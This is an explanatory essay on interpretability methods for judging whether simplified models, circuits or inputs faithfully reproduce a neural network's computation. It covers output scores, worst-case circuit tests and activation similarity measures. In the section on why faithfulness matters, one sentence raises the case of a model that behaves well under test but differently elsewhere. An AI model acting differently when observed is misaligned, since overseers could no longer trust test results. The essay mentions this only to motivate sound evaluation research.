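# How to judge whether a simplified model or input computes the same thing as the original

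## What "computing the same thing" can mean

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Large networks contain billions of learned numbers, too many for anyone to read, so researchers often study something simpler instead. They may remove most of a network's components and examine the rest, or blank out most of an image and check whether the network still gives the same answer. The resulting explanation describes the simplified version, and it holds for the original only if both compute the same thing. "Computing the same thing" has several meanings, some much harder to establish than others, and authors do not always say which one they intend.

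### Networks and their stand-ins

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes a new list on. The numbers an internal layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. The last layer of an image classifier gives one score per label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

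Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. Some contributions come from *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, such as from a name early in a sentence to the place where the name has to appear again. The rest come from small networks called MLPs, which work on one token's position at a time.

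A researcher can pause a neural network midway through a run, change any activation and let it continue. *Ablation* replaces a component's activations with zero, an average or another fixed value to see what depends on them. *Patching* replaces them with activations from a run on another input. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If it no longer does so when one attention head's output is set to zero, the answer depends on that head in some way. If patching in the same head's output from a sentence about the Colosseum makes the model answer "Rome", the head evidently carries information about which landmark or city is in question. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both operations as cases of holding one variable fixed while the rest of the system runs. Patching uses only values that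 occur on some actual input, whereas zero may be a value the component never takes.

The *original model* is the trained network that someone wants to explain, and a *simplified model* is anything simpler that stands in for it. One kind of simplified model is a compressed copy. *CEG4N* (2022), for example, compares a network with its quantised copy, which stores the same weights at lower precision. A *student* is a separate, smaller network that learns to imitate a larger teacher. For example, a six-layer student might imitate a twelve-layer teacher. A *circuit* is a subset of the original model's own components and connections that researchers believe produces a given behaviour, such as the few attention heads that supply "Mary" after "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". A *replacement model* is the original with some layers swapped for *transcoders*, which are networks trained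 to predict a layer's output from its input. Transcoders are sparse, meaning that only a few of their units are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret.

A *simplified input* removes part of what the model is given and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a researcher might grey out everything in a photograph except a dog's head. If a classifier still outputs "dog", the head is enough to produce that output, but it may not be what produced it for the full photograph.

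### Outputs, activations and steps

The most modest claim about a simplified model is *output agreement*, which means that its outputs match the original model's on a stated set of inputs. *Representational similarity* means that the two models' internal activations are alike under a stated score. *Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the simplified model reaches its output by the same intermediate steps as the original. These claims are ordered by ambition more than by strict logic, because two networks can have similar activations in a middle layer and still produce different outputs.

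Two methods can agree on every output without either being mechanistically faithful to the other. Repeated addition finds 23 × 14 by starting from zero and adding 23 fourteen times to reach 322. The school method splits 14 into 4 and 10, works out 4 × 23 = 92 and 10 × 23 = 230, and adds the two to get 322. Both methods give the right product for every pair of whole numbers, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. But they take different steps to get there. For 23 × 987, repeated addition needs 987 additions, while the school method needs three partial products and a sum.

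Two methods can also share intermediate values and still compute differently. The school method's partial products for 23 × 14, 92 and 230, are also running totals in repeated addition, after the fourth and tenth steps. Even an ablation can miss the difference. If 92 is replaced with zero, the school method returns 0 + 230 = 230, and repeated addition, reset to zero after its fourth step, makes ten more additions and also returns 230. Zeroing only the 230 gives 92 in both cases. Zeroing both numbers reveals the difference, because the school method returns 0, while repeated addition still has four additions to make and returns 92. Repeated addition builds the 230 from the 92, whereas the school method computes the two numbers independently.

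### Which inputs, how close, in how much detail

A claim of sameness is incomplete until its author has filled in three blanks: the inputs over which it holds, the tolerance, and the level of detail. For output agreement the inputs and the tolerance fit in one line:

for all x in D, d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ δ

Here f is the original model, g the simplified model, D the set of inputs, d a measure of the distance between two outputs, and δ the largest distance that still counts as agreement. When the input is simplified instead of the model, the comparison is between f(x) and f(x′), where x′ is the simplified version of x.

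The choice of d and δ can change whether the simplified version counts as computing the same thing. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), which is about proving that two networks agree, defines networks as ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the set, and top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same label. Neither implies the other. Suppose the original model gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, and the simplified model gives 0.49 and 0.51. Each probability has moved by only 0.02, but the top label has changed. If the original gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the simplified model gives 0.51 and 0.49, the top label is the same, but each probability has moved by 0.48. The second case may be acceptable to someone who wants a compressed classifier, but it should not be to someone who wants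 to know how sure the original model was.

Inputs of the kind used to train the model or fit the simplification are *in distribution*, and all others are *out of distribution*. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, a 1998 lecture text, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagines a sealed box that emits electrical spikes. A double spike nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. A short program could reproduce this record perfectly and still reveal almost nothing about the box. The box transmits English words in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box is given German text, the regularity disappears, so the program matches the box only on English text.

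D raises a further difficulty for explanations that alter the input, because the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines the faithfulness of an attribution (a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed) relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. It also requires that training has prepared the model for those interventions, so if the test masks words, the training must have included masked text.

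The level of detail is the blank that people most often leave empty, and a dispute over very small networks shows what it can hide. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap round to 0 at 59 as hours do at 12. The networks place each number at a point on a circle. One network, they reported, adds the two angles, as a clock hand does. Another averages the two points and finds which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, hence "Pizza". For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, on one circle, the two procedures give these scores:

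Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The constant w is 2πk/59, where the whole number k sets the spacing around the circle. Both scores peak at the correct c, so the idealised procedures always agree on the answer. The Pizza score also has a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. With k = 1, this factor equals 1 when the inputs are equal and falls to about 0.03 when they differ by 29. Real networks use several circles, so some can give a strong score where others give a weak one. Zhong and colleagues looked for this dependence in trained networks. Their measure is near 0 when the correct answer's score varies only with a − b, and near 1 when a − b makes little difference to it. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network, and they concluded that the two run qualitatively different algorithms.

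*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both networks in less detail and finds that they use the same algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the sum is the candidate that the sets share. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer builds it with a linked list or a queue.

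That much is compatible with the 2023 result, since two programs can share a plan but differ in their code. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, also dispute the difference at the finer level. They analysed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Within a group of neurons tuned to the same circle, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to the first layer of neurons, for both Clock and Pizza, and in both networks those inputs lay on the same disc. On the 2023 account, the Clock network should not have a disc there. This second disagreement is therefore about fact, and choosing a different level of description cannot resolve it. The two networks do differ measurably in their scores. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on what happens inside them and partly on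 how fine a difference one chooses to count.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced the same problem decades earlier with the human mind, whose workings they could not inspect directly. Pylyshyn calls a theory *weakly equivalent* to a person if it accounts only for the person's input-output behaviour. A theory that also claims to give the algorithm behind the behaviour aims to be *strongly equivalent*. He also uses arithmetic as an example. Computers add and multiply with binary operations that pupils don't learn at school, so a machine that gets every sum right may still be a poor model of a pupil. Weak equivalence is an older name for output agreement, and strong equivalence corresponds to mechanistic faithfulness.

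Pylyshyn thought behaviour could help establish the strong kind, provided one sorts it into different types of evidence. He describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorised a few letters, then saw one letter and pressed a button to say whether it belonged to the set. Their answers don't help identify the method they used, because any method of looking up a letter would produce the same ones. Their reaction times are more useful. These rose in a straight line with the size of the set, which suggests that people checked the letters one by one. They also rose equally steeply for "yes" and "no". If people had stopped on finding the letter, each extra item would have added about twice as much time to the "no" cases, where the search must run to the end. The equal slopes therefore suggest that people searched the whole list every time.

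*Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Pylyshyn's 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, turns this into a partial criterion. Two programs count as the same algorithm only if their use of resources, such as the number of steps, varies with the input in the same way. Repeated addition and the school method therefore count as different algorithms. Pylyshyn regards the condition as necessary but insufficient, and it leaves open what counts as one step, which he calls the level of aggregation. If the basic operations are too large, they may hide the important computation. If they are too small, the pattern that explains the behaviour gets lost. He offers no simple rule for filling this level-of-detail blank. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is more pessimistic about behavioural evidence. It contends that neither timing nor verbal reports can decide between competing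 models unless the models' states correspond systematically to types of brain state, and that researchers therefore have to study mental procedures together with the brain.

Pylyshyn had recommended comparing the intermediate stages of a program with those a person passes through, but psychologists had to infer a person's stages from eye movements or from people thinking aloud. With a neural network, a researcher can read the activations exactly, on any input, as often as needed. This access gave rise to the hope that similar activations might bridge the gap between weak and strong equivalence. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah (2025) illustrates the intuition with sorting algorithms. If two of them are forced to have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm.

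The intuition is sound, but it needs a good spread of inputs, because different methods can go through the same steps on some of them. Insertion sort takes each item and inserts it in order among the items before it, while selection sort repeatedly swaps the smallest remaining item to the front of the unsorted part. On the list 3, 1, 2, both go through 1, 3, 2 and then reach 1, 2, 3. On 3, 2, 1, insertion sort goes through 2, 3, 1, while selection sort finishes after one swap.

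Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanisms. They define explanatory faithfulness over a data distribution as the extent to which the activations the explanation gives for each layer closely match the model's own. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) restates this definition and treats a close enough match of activations at every layer as having the same mechanism.

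That is a demanding standard, and comparisons in practice usually fall well short of it. The units of two separately trained networks have no known correspondence, so researchers compare the networks through summary scores such as CKA and RSA, often at only a handful of layers. Even models that match at every layer can differ in how they compute each layer from the one before, as Olah found with a small transcoder that had memorised an example which the original model treated like any other.

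### Whether faithfulness matters beyond prediction

The distinction matters mostly because people use networks in situations they haven't tested, and these are the situations that concern safety research. A model that works out arithmetic and one that recalls memorised answers may do equally well on familiar problems and fail differently on new ones. A more worrying case is a model that behaves well under test because of a process that would make it behave differently elsewhere. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, want to know what it will do after further training, and study tasks whose boundaries nobody has defined precisely. An explanation is supposed to hold beyond that sample. Olah considers unfaithful stand-ins so serious because a different mechanism may generalise differently, and the explanation would then fail where people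 most need it.

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic faithfulness matters beyond predicting a model's outputs on new inputs. Some think it doesn't, so if a replacement model skips a step that the original takes, they ask for an input on which the outputs differ. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models' explanations of their own answers. An observer tries to predict the model's answer to a closely related question, with and without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate.

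Others hold that faithfulness requires more than correct prediction. They give the example of two models that multiply perfectly by different methods. The models agree on every input, in distribution or out of it, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. On this view, a replacement model is meant to show people how the original model solved the task, and matching its outputs, even perfectly, does not show them that.

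Geiger and colleagues come close to the prediction side through a different argument. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, we have to specify which activations represent which of the algorithm's variables. They report a theorem by Sutter and others showing that if any such mapping is allowed, however complicated, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Without limits on the mapping, saying that the network implements a particular algorithm therefore adds no information beyond the fact that it solves the task. They suggest that some of these claims are explanatory because they help predict behaviour nobody has yet observed.

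The multiplication argument is right about the concept, and there are also two practical reasons to care about differences in mechanism that don't show in the outputs. The first is that nobody can know that a difference will never show. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check, and evidence about its steps is among the few kinds of evidence about the untested ones, so even someone who cares only about prediction has reason to collect it. The second is that developers also retrain models, prune them, edit them and monitor their activations. Two mechanisms with identical outputs can respond differently to all of this, just as the two ways of multiplying returned 0 and 92 after the same damage. A defender of the prediction view can accept this point by counting behaviour after retraining or editing among the things to predict. The remaining disagreement is then about differences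 that no input, edit or retraining would ever reveal, and it is hard to see what safety would lose by ignoring those.

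## Comparing outputs, and on which inputs

Researchers can compare outputs without looking inside either model, so this is usually the first test they run and sometimes the only one. But a badly chosen score or set of inputs can make a poor simplification look faithful.

### Four scores and what each one misses

The score that a language model's last layer gives to each token in its vocabulary is called a *logit*. The standard formula for turning logits z into probabilities p is softmax:

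p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of inputs on which both models give their highest logit to the same token. It ignores the other tokens and how far ahead the winner is. *KL divergence* covers the whole distribution. If the original model gives probabilities p and the simplified model gives q, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The result is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. *Logit difference* covers only two tokens, usually the right answer and a tempting wrong one:

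logit difference = z_right − z_wrong = ln(p_right / p_wrong)

Suppose a vocabulary has just three tokens, "Mary" is the right answer, and an original model and two simplified ones give these probabilities:

| | Mary | John | the | Top token | KL from the original | Logit difference, Mary − John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | Mary | 0 | 0.02 |
| Model A | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.010 | Mary | 2.69 | 6.90 |
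| Model B | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.802 | the | 1.55 | 0.02 |

Model A has the same top token as the original, but it puts almost all its probability on "Mary", where the original splits it between two names. Its KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.989) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.001) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01), or about −0.34 + 3.04 + 0 = 2.7. The large term comes from "John", which has a probability of 0.49 in the original and 0.001 in model A. Swapping the two distributions gives only 0.67, so authors need to state which direction they used. Model B matches the original's logit difference exactly but gives a different answer, which the logit difference misses because it leaves out "the".

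*Share of loss recovered* is a measure for running text. A model's loss on a token is −ln of the probability it gave to that token, so lower is better. Researchers average the loss L over a text for the original model, the simplified model and a baseline, which is usually the original with the part under study ablated:

share recovered = (L_baseline − L_simplified) / (L_baseline − L_original)

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) score circuits with a formula of the same form, but use logit difference instead of loss.

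This number depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the original's loss is 3.0 and the simplified model's is 3.3. Against a baseline of 10, the simplified model recovers 96% of the loss. Against a milder baseline of 4, it recovers 70%, although the gap between the two models is the same. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If the original's losses on two tokens are 1 and 3 and the simplified model's are 3 and 1, the share is 100% even though the models differ on both tokens. A share above 100% means the simplified model predicts the text better than the original, which is also a mismatch. In the table, for example, if the next token is "Mary", model A's loss is 0.01 and the original's is 0.69.

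*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends KL divergence for comparing full outputs and logit difference for a specific task, and treats agreement between several measures as stronger evidence than any one of them. Probability is a weaker choice because, near 0 and 1, it changes little when the logits change. With only two possible tokens, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 increases the right answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising the difference from 5 to 7 increases the probability only from 0.993 to 0.999. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in patching experiments on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, probability made the last token of a sentence's subject look more important than logit difference did.

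### Averages and worst cases

Papers usually report these scores as averages, which can hide large differences on individual inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) computed the KL divergence separately for each input on three published circuits. They ran each circuit by patching everything outside it with values from another prompt for the same task, using a million pairs of prompts per circuit. For the GPT-2 small circuit that handles the indirect-object task (the earlier example of Mary, John and the drink), the mean divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. In the worst case, a prompt in which Sean gives Tiffany a basketball, the original model's top token was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

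Several of the other bad prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that some components outside the circuit matter only when the gift is romantic, and an average over all gifts would hide such a pattern. Their pairing of prompts was harsh because the replacement values could come from a sentence about a different place and object. When they used the same place and object in both prompts, the mean fell to 0.59, but the worst cases were still about 15 standard deviations above it.

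Another of the three circuits completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. Its worst divergence from the original model was 5.31, yet the two had the same top token in all ten of the circuit's worst cases. The circuit is acceptable for predicting which year the model will give, but it is a poor guide to how the model distributes probability over the possible years.

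### Bracket models that agree only on familiar data

All these prompts came from the narrow templates that researchers had used to find the circuits. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the data changes. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. After "( [ ] {", for instance, the only correct closing bracket is "}". The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from the matching opening bracket.

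The in-distribution test strings used the same patterns of opening and closing brackets as the training data, but with different bracket types. Other test sets contained new patterns or deeper nesting. The original models were perfect on the familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. Their first layer appeared to compute the depth at each position, meaning the number of brackets still open. The attention head in the second layer then appeared to use the depth to find the matching bracket.

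An attention head does this search with two lists of numbers per token, a *query* and a *key*. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more attention the head gives that other token. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second-layer head in three ways. The first used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, and kept only the first few of 32 dimensions. The second grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre. They fitted these two simplifications to 1,000 training strings. The third, one-hot attention, needs no data and puts all the attention on the best-matching token instead of spreading it over several.

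The simplified model, with only four dimensions, matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. Agreement fell on new patterns and on deeper nesting, and clustering gave a similar result. The original models handled new patterns almost perfectly, so anyone judging those models by the four-dimensional version would have underestimated them.

One-hot attention erred in the other direction. It matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. On deep strings, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over the others. For example, suppose the right bracket's key scores 3 points more than each competitor. Since e³ is about 20, softmax gives the right bracket half the attention when there are 20 competitors and a quarter when there are 60. One-hot attention gives it all the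 attention in both cases. This makes the simplified model a less accurate explanation of the original, because it succeeds where the original fails.

### What the simplifications lose

With eight dimensions, the SVD version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still did well. At shallower depths, both models tended to make the same mistake, attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries encodes whether the depth is odd or even. Friedman and colleagues concluded that the simplified versions keep coarse features like parity and lose finer distinctions that the original needs on unfamiliar strings.

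They offer two explanations, which call for different remedies. The data used to fit the simplification may not include the relevant inputs. If the training strings stop at depth 10, SVD may discard a direction that the model uses only for depth 12, and fitting it to deeper strings might help. But a feature may also be present in the fitting data and vary too little for SVD to keep it. Suppose one coordinate is +10 at even depths and −10 at odd ones, while another is +1 or −1 and separates depth 8 from depth 10. Their variances are 100 and 1. Keeping only the first coordinate preserves 99% of the variance but makes depths 8 and 10 identical. Adding data doesn't solve this unless it also makes the weak feature vary more.

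A later experiment supports the missing-inputs explanation. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations through a small number of active units, to a small network's activations on in-distribution inputs. As the inputs moved further from that distribution, the autoencoder became steadily less faithful to the network. A version that adapted to the new inputs stayed close to the network throughout.

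Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in a more realistic task. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time with SVD. Where the original model was correct, the simplified model agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. They found no discernible gap on Java with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because other features of human-written code also help predict the type of bracket.

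The gap was larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages. This head appears to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Such copying depends on attending to exactly the right place, whereas a space or keyword is often predictable from nearby characters.

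In another test, which used artificial commands such as "turn thrice", there was no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small gap when sequences were longer. So a simplification doesn't always fail on new data, and success on one kind of new data is weak evidence about another kind. All these models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps.

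### Circuits on changed prompts

Circuits show the same two kinds of error. The standard explanation of the indirect-object circuit is that it finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added short sentences about Mary, so that her name also occurred more than once. If the explanation were right, the circuit would then fail, because no unrepeated name remains.

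| Mentions of Mary | Original's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The original model did worse as the mentions of Mary increased, but the circuit did not. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to how it was tested. Running the circuit alone means ablating every path outside it, and this left John's second mention as the only name that could reach the heads that detect repetition. The ablation therefore helped the circuit produce the right answer. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit answered correctly would have counted this as good generalisation.

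Underestimates are also common. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four simple tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs, while only one did in 86 pairs and neither did in 7. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a given box contains. For one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

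When researchers find a circuit on a broad mixture of inputs, high scores don't show whether it uses one mechanism or several. Rai and colleagues tried an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, about as well as or better than the circuits found on each task alone. But those separate circuits had failed on each other's task, and 98% of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of them, so the mixed circuit probably combines two mechanisms. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead keeps only the components that provably stay in the circuit under a limited number of changes to the dataset. Its circuits were smaller and performed better out of distribution.

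### When several explanations pass

A wider range of inputs should at least help researchers choose between rival explanations. The 2026 series "Which Circuit is it?" tests this on a network small enough to list every possible subcircuit. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of two neurons each, and its ten connections can be kept or cut in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways.

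Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Many of these were not contained in one another, and some had the same number of connections but different wiring, so choosing the smallest did not identify a single subcircuit. With random noise added to the inputs, all the subcircuits sometimes disagreed with the full network, but the noise did not clearly separate the two leading candidates, numbers 34 and 44. For the input (0, 0), number 44 seemed to follow the network's logits better, while number 34 matched slightly more of its yes-or-no answers. Stretching the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), did not clearly separate the two either.

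The authors had trained this network on noisy inputs. When they trained another with almost no noise, its subcircuits differed more from one another, but the tests ranked them differently. Number 44 coped better with noise than number 47, while number 47 did better out of distribution. Some subcircuits even outperformed the full network under noise. Training had fixed the new network's behaviour at the four corner points but left it largely unconstrained elsewhere, so a subcircuit had less of a consistent rule to reproduce. One toy network can't establish how often this problem occurs in large models, but it shows that the problem can arise even when researchers know the right answers and have listed every candidate. The next post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, changed activations inside the network, which favoured number 34 by a margin too small to convince the authors.

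Comparing outputs may not single out one candidate, whatever test inputs are used. A candidate passes if it stays within the tolerance on every test input, so adding inputs can rule out candidates but can't bring any back. No candidates may pass if the tolerance is strict. Many may pass because if one does, so do any that differ from it only in their steps, like the two ways of multiplying. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found overwhelming evidence that many candidates can pass in small networks. Where inputs vary continuously, no finite test covers them all, though a proof sometimes can.

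Average scores aren't even reliable for ruling out candidates, because the ranking can depend on the mix of test inputs the researcher chose. Suppose candidate A disagrees with the original on 1% of familiar inputs and 20% of shifted ones, and candidate B on 5% and 10%. If a tenth of the test inputs are shifted, A has the lower average disagreement, at 2.9% against 5.5%. If half are shifted, B has the lower average, at 7.5% against 10.5%.

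### The case for shifted data, and an objection

Testing on shifted data is still worthwhile, because it can expose explanations that work only on the examples used to develop them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue briefly in *Position* that if an explanation has identified a real mechanism, it should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that preserve the mechanism and break competing shortcuts. As a precedent, they cite language models that did well on a standard test of logical inference by relying on features of sentence structure, but failed when researchers built examples where those features pointed to the wrong answer.

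The original model may use a different mechanism on the new inputs, in which case a mismatch there would not show that the explanation was wrong about the old ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to recognise properly nested brackets, using data that a model could also classify by checking whether each string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All of the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A small group instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule would have failed on half of the negative examples in the familiar data, so these models must have been doing something else there.

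The objection limits what a failed test proves, which is why Biderman and colleagues specify shifts that preserve the mechanism. But if the original model changes its method on the new inputs, the explanation doesn't apply to them, however well it works on familiar data.

### Choosing the test inputs

The following procedure puts these lessons in a workable order.

1. Write down which inputs the claim covers, the measure and the tolerance before running the comparison. KL divergence on each input suits a claim about the whole output, and logit difference suits a claim about one choice. Compare the simplified model with the original, not with the right answers, and report separately the inputs that the original gets wrong.

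2. Draw new inputs from the familiar distribution, leaving out any that helped to build the simplification. Report a high percentile as well as the mean. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many inputs this takes. With 1,049 independent inputs, for example, the sixth-largest divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, at 99.9% probability, takes 31,236 inputs.

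3. Read the worst cases and look for something they share, such as a romantic gift. Then write more inputs of that kind to find out whether the pattern is real.

4. Change one property at a time, such as length, nesting depth or vocabulary, and increase the change in steps. Report each property separately, so that a good score on one can't hide a failure on another.

5. List the rival explanations and build inputs on which they disagree. For the bracket classifiers of Li and colleagues, two strings are enough to separate the three rules. The nesting rule rejects both ")(" and "())(", the counting rule accepts both, and the first-bracket rule accepts only "())(".

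6. Include inputs on which the explanation predicts that the original model will fail, like the sentences that repeat both names. If the original succeeds on them, the explanation is incomplete even if the simplified model succeeds too.

7. Run a control, such as a random circuit of the same size, on the same inputs. If it scores about as well as the proposed circuit, the test is too easy to support the claim.

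8. Keep at least one kind of shift for the end. Once a researcher has adjusted the simplified model to fix its failures on some inputs, those inputs are in distribution, and only new ones can show whether the repair generalises.

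## Scoring how similar two sets of activations are

Two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, so the next step is to compare their activations. Researchers can't just subtract one model's activations from the other's, because the neurons of separately trained networks have no known correspondence and the layers may differ in size. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, but it would make the two versions look different in a neuron-by-neuron comparison.

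Similarity scores avoid this problem by comparing how the two layers arrange the same inputs. If both layers respond similarly to two cats and quite differently to a lorry, they are alike in that respect, whichever neurons are involved. In the formulas below, X is a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron. Y is the table for the other layer, with the same inputs in the same order.

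### From activations to one number

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with each other and with computer models. The researcher chooses a distance measure, computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each system, and correlates the two tables of distances (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*).

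Suppose two models have one neuron each and receive four inputs. Model A's activations are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and model B's are −2, −1, 20 and 2. Both models answer "yes" when the activation is above zero, so both answer no, no, yes, yes. The distances are:

| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 22 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 18 |

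The Pearson correlation between the rows is −0.15, and the Spearman (rank) correlation is 0.18. So by RSA, the two models have almost no similarity, even though they agree on every answer.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses dot products where RSA uses distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing neural networks. Most researchers use the linear version, which takes three steps.

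1. Subtract each neuron's average over the inputs, so that every column of X and Y has a mean of zero.
2. Compute the *Gram matrices* K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K_ij is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. It is large and positive when both inputs move the layer away from its average in the same direction.
3. Treat each Gram matrix as one long list of n² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

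CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / (√(Σ_ij K_ij²) × √(Σ_ij L_ij²))

The result is between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the two Gram matrices are proportional. The same number can also come from comparing neurons instead of inputs:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With one neuron per model, this formula reduces to the squared correlation between the two lists of activations. Model A's activations already average zero. Model B's average 4.75, and subtracting this leaves −6.75, −5.75, 15.25 and −2.75. The dot product of the two lists is 29, and their sums of squares are 10 and 318.75, so

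CKA = 29² / (10 × 318.75) ≈ 0.26

A single input causes the low score. If model B's third activation were 1 instead of 20, CKA would be exactly 1. A threshold at zero depends only on the sign of the activation, whereas CKA and RSA also depend on its size.

The two scores are closely related, because the squared distance between inputs i and j equals K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes RSA as similar to CKA except that it uses distances instead of dot products. Researchers can also replace the dot product in CKA with another measure of similarity, such as the RBF kernel, which falls off with distance and can be tuned to emphasise close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments.

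### What each score ignores

Two older methods are common alternatives. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has as many pairs as the smaller layer has neurons. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. A variant called PWCCA gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the layer's activity.

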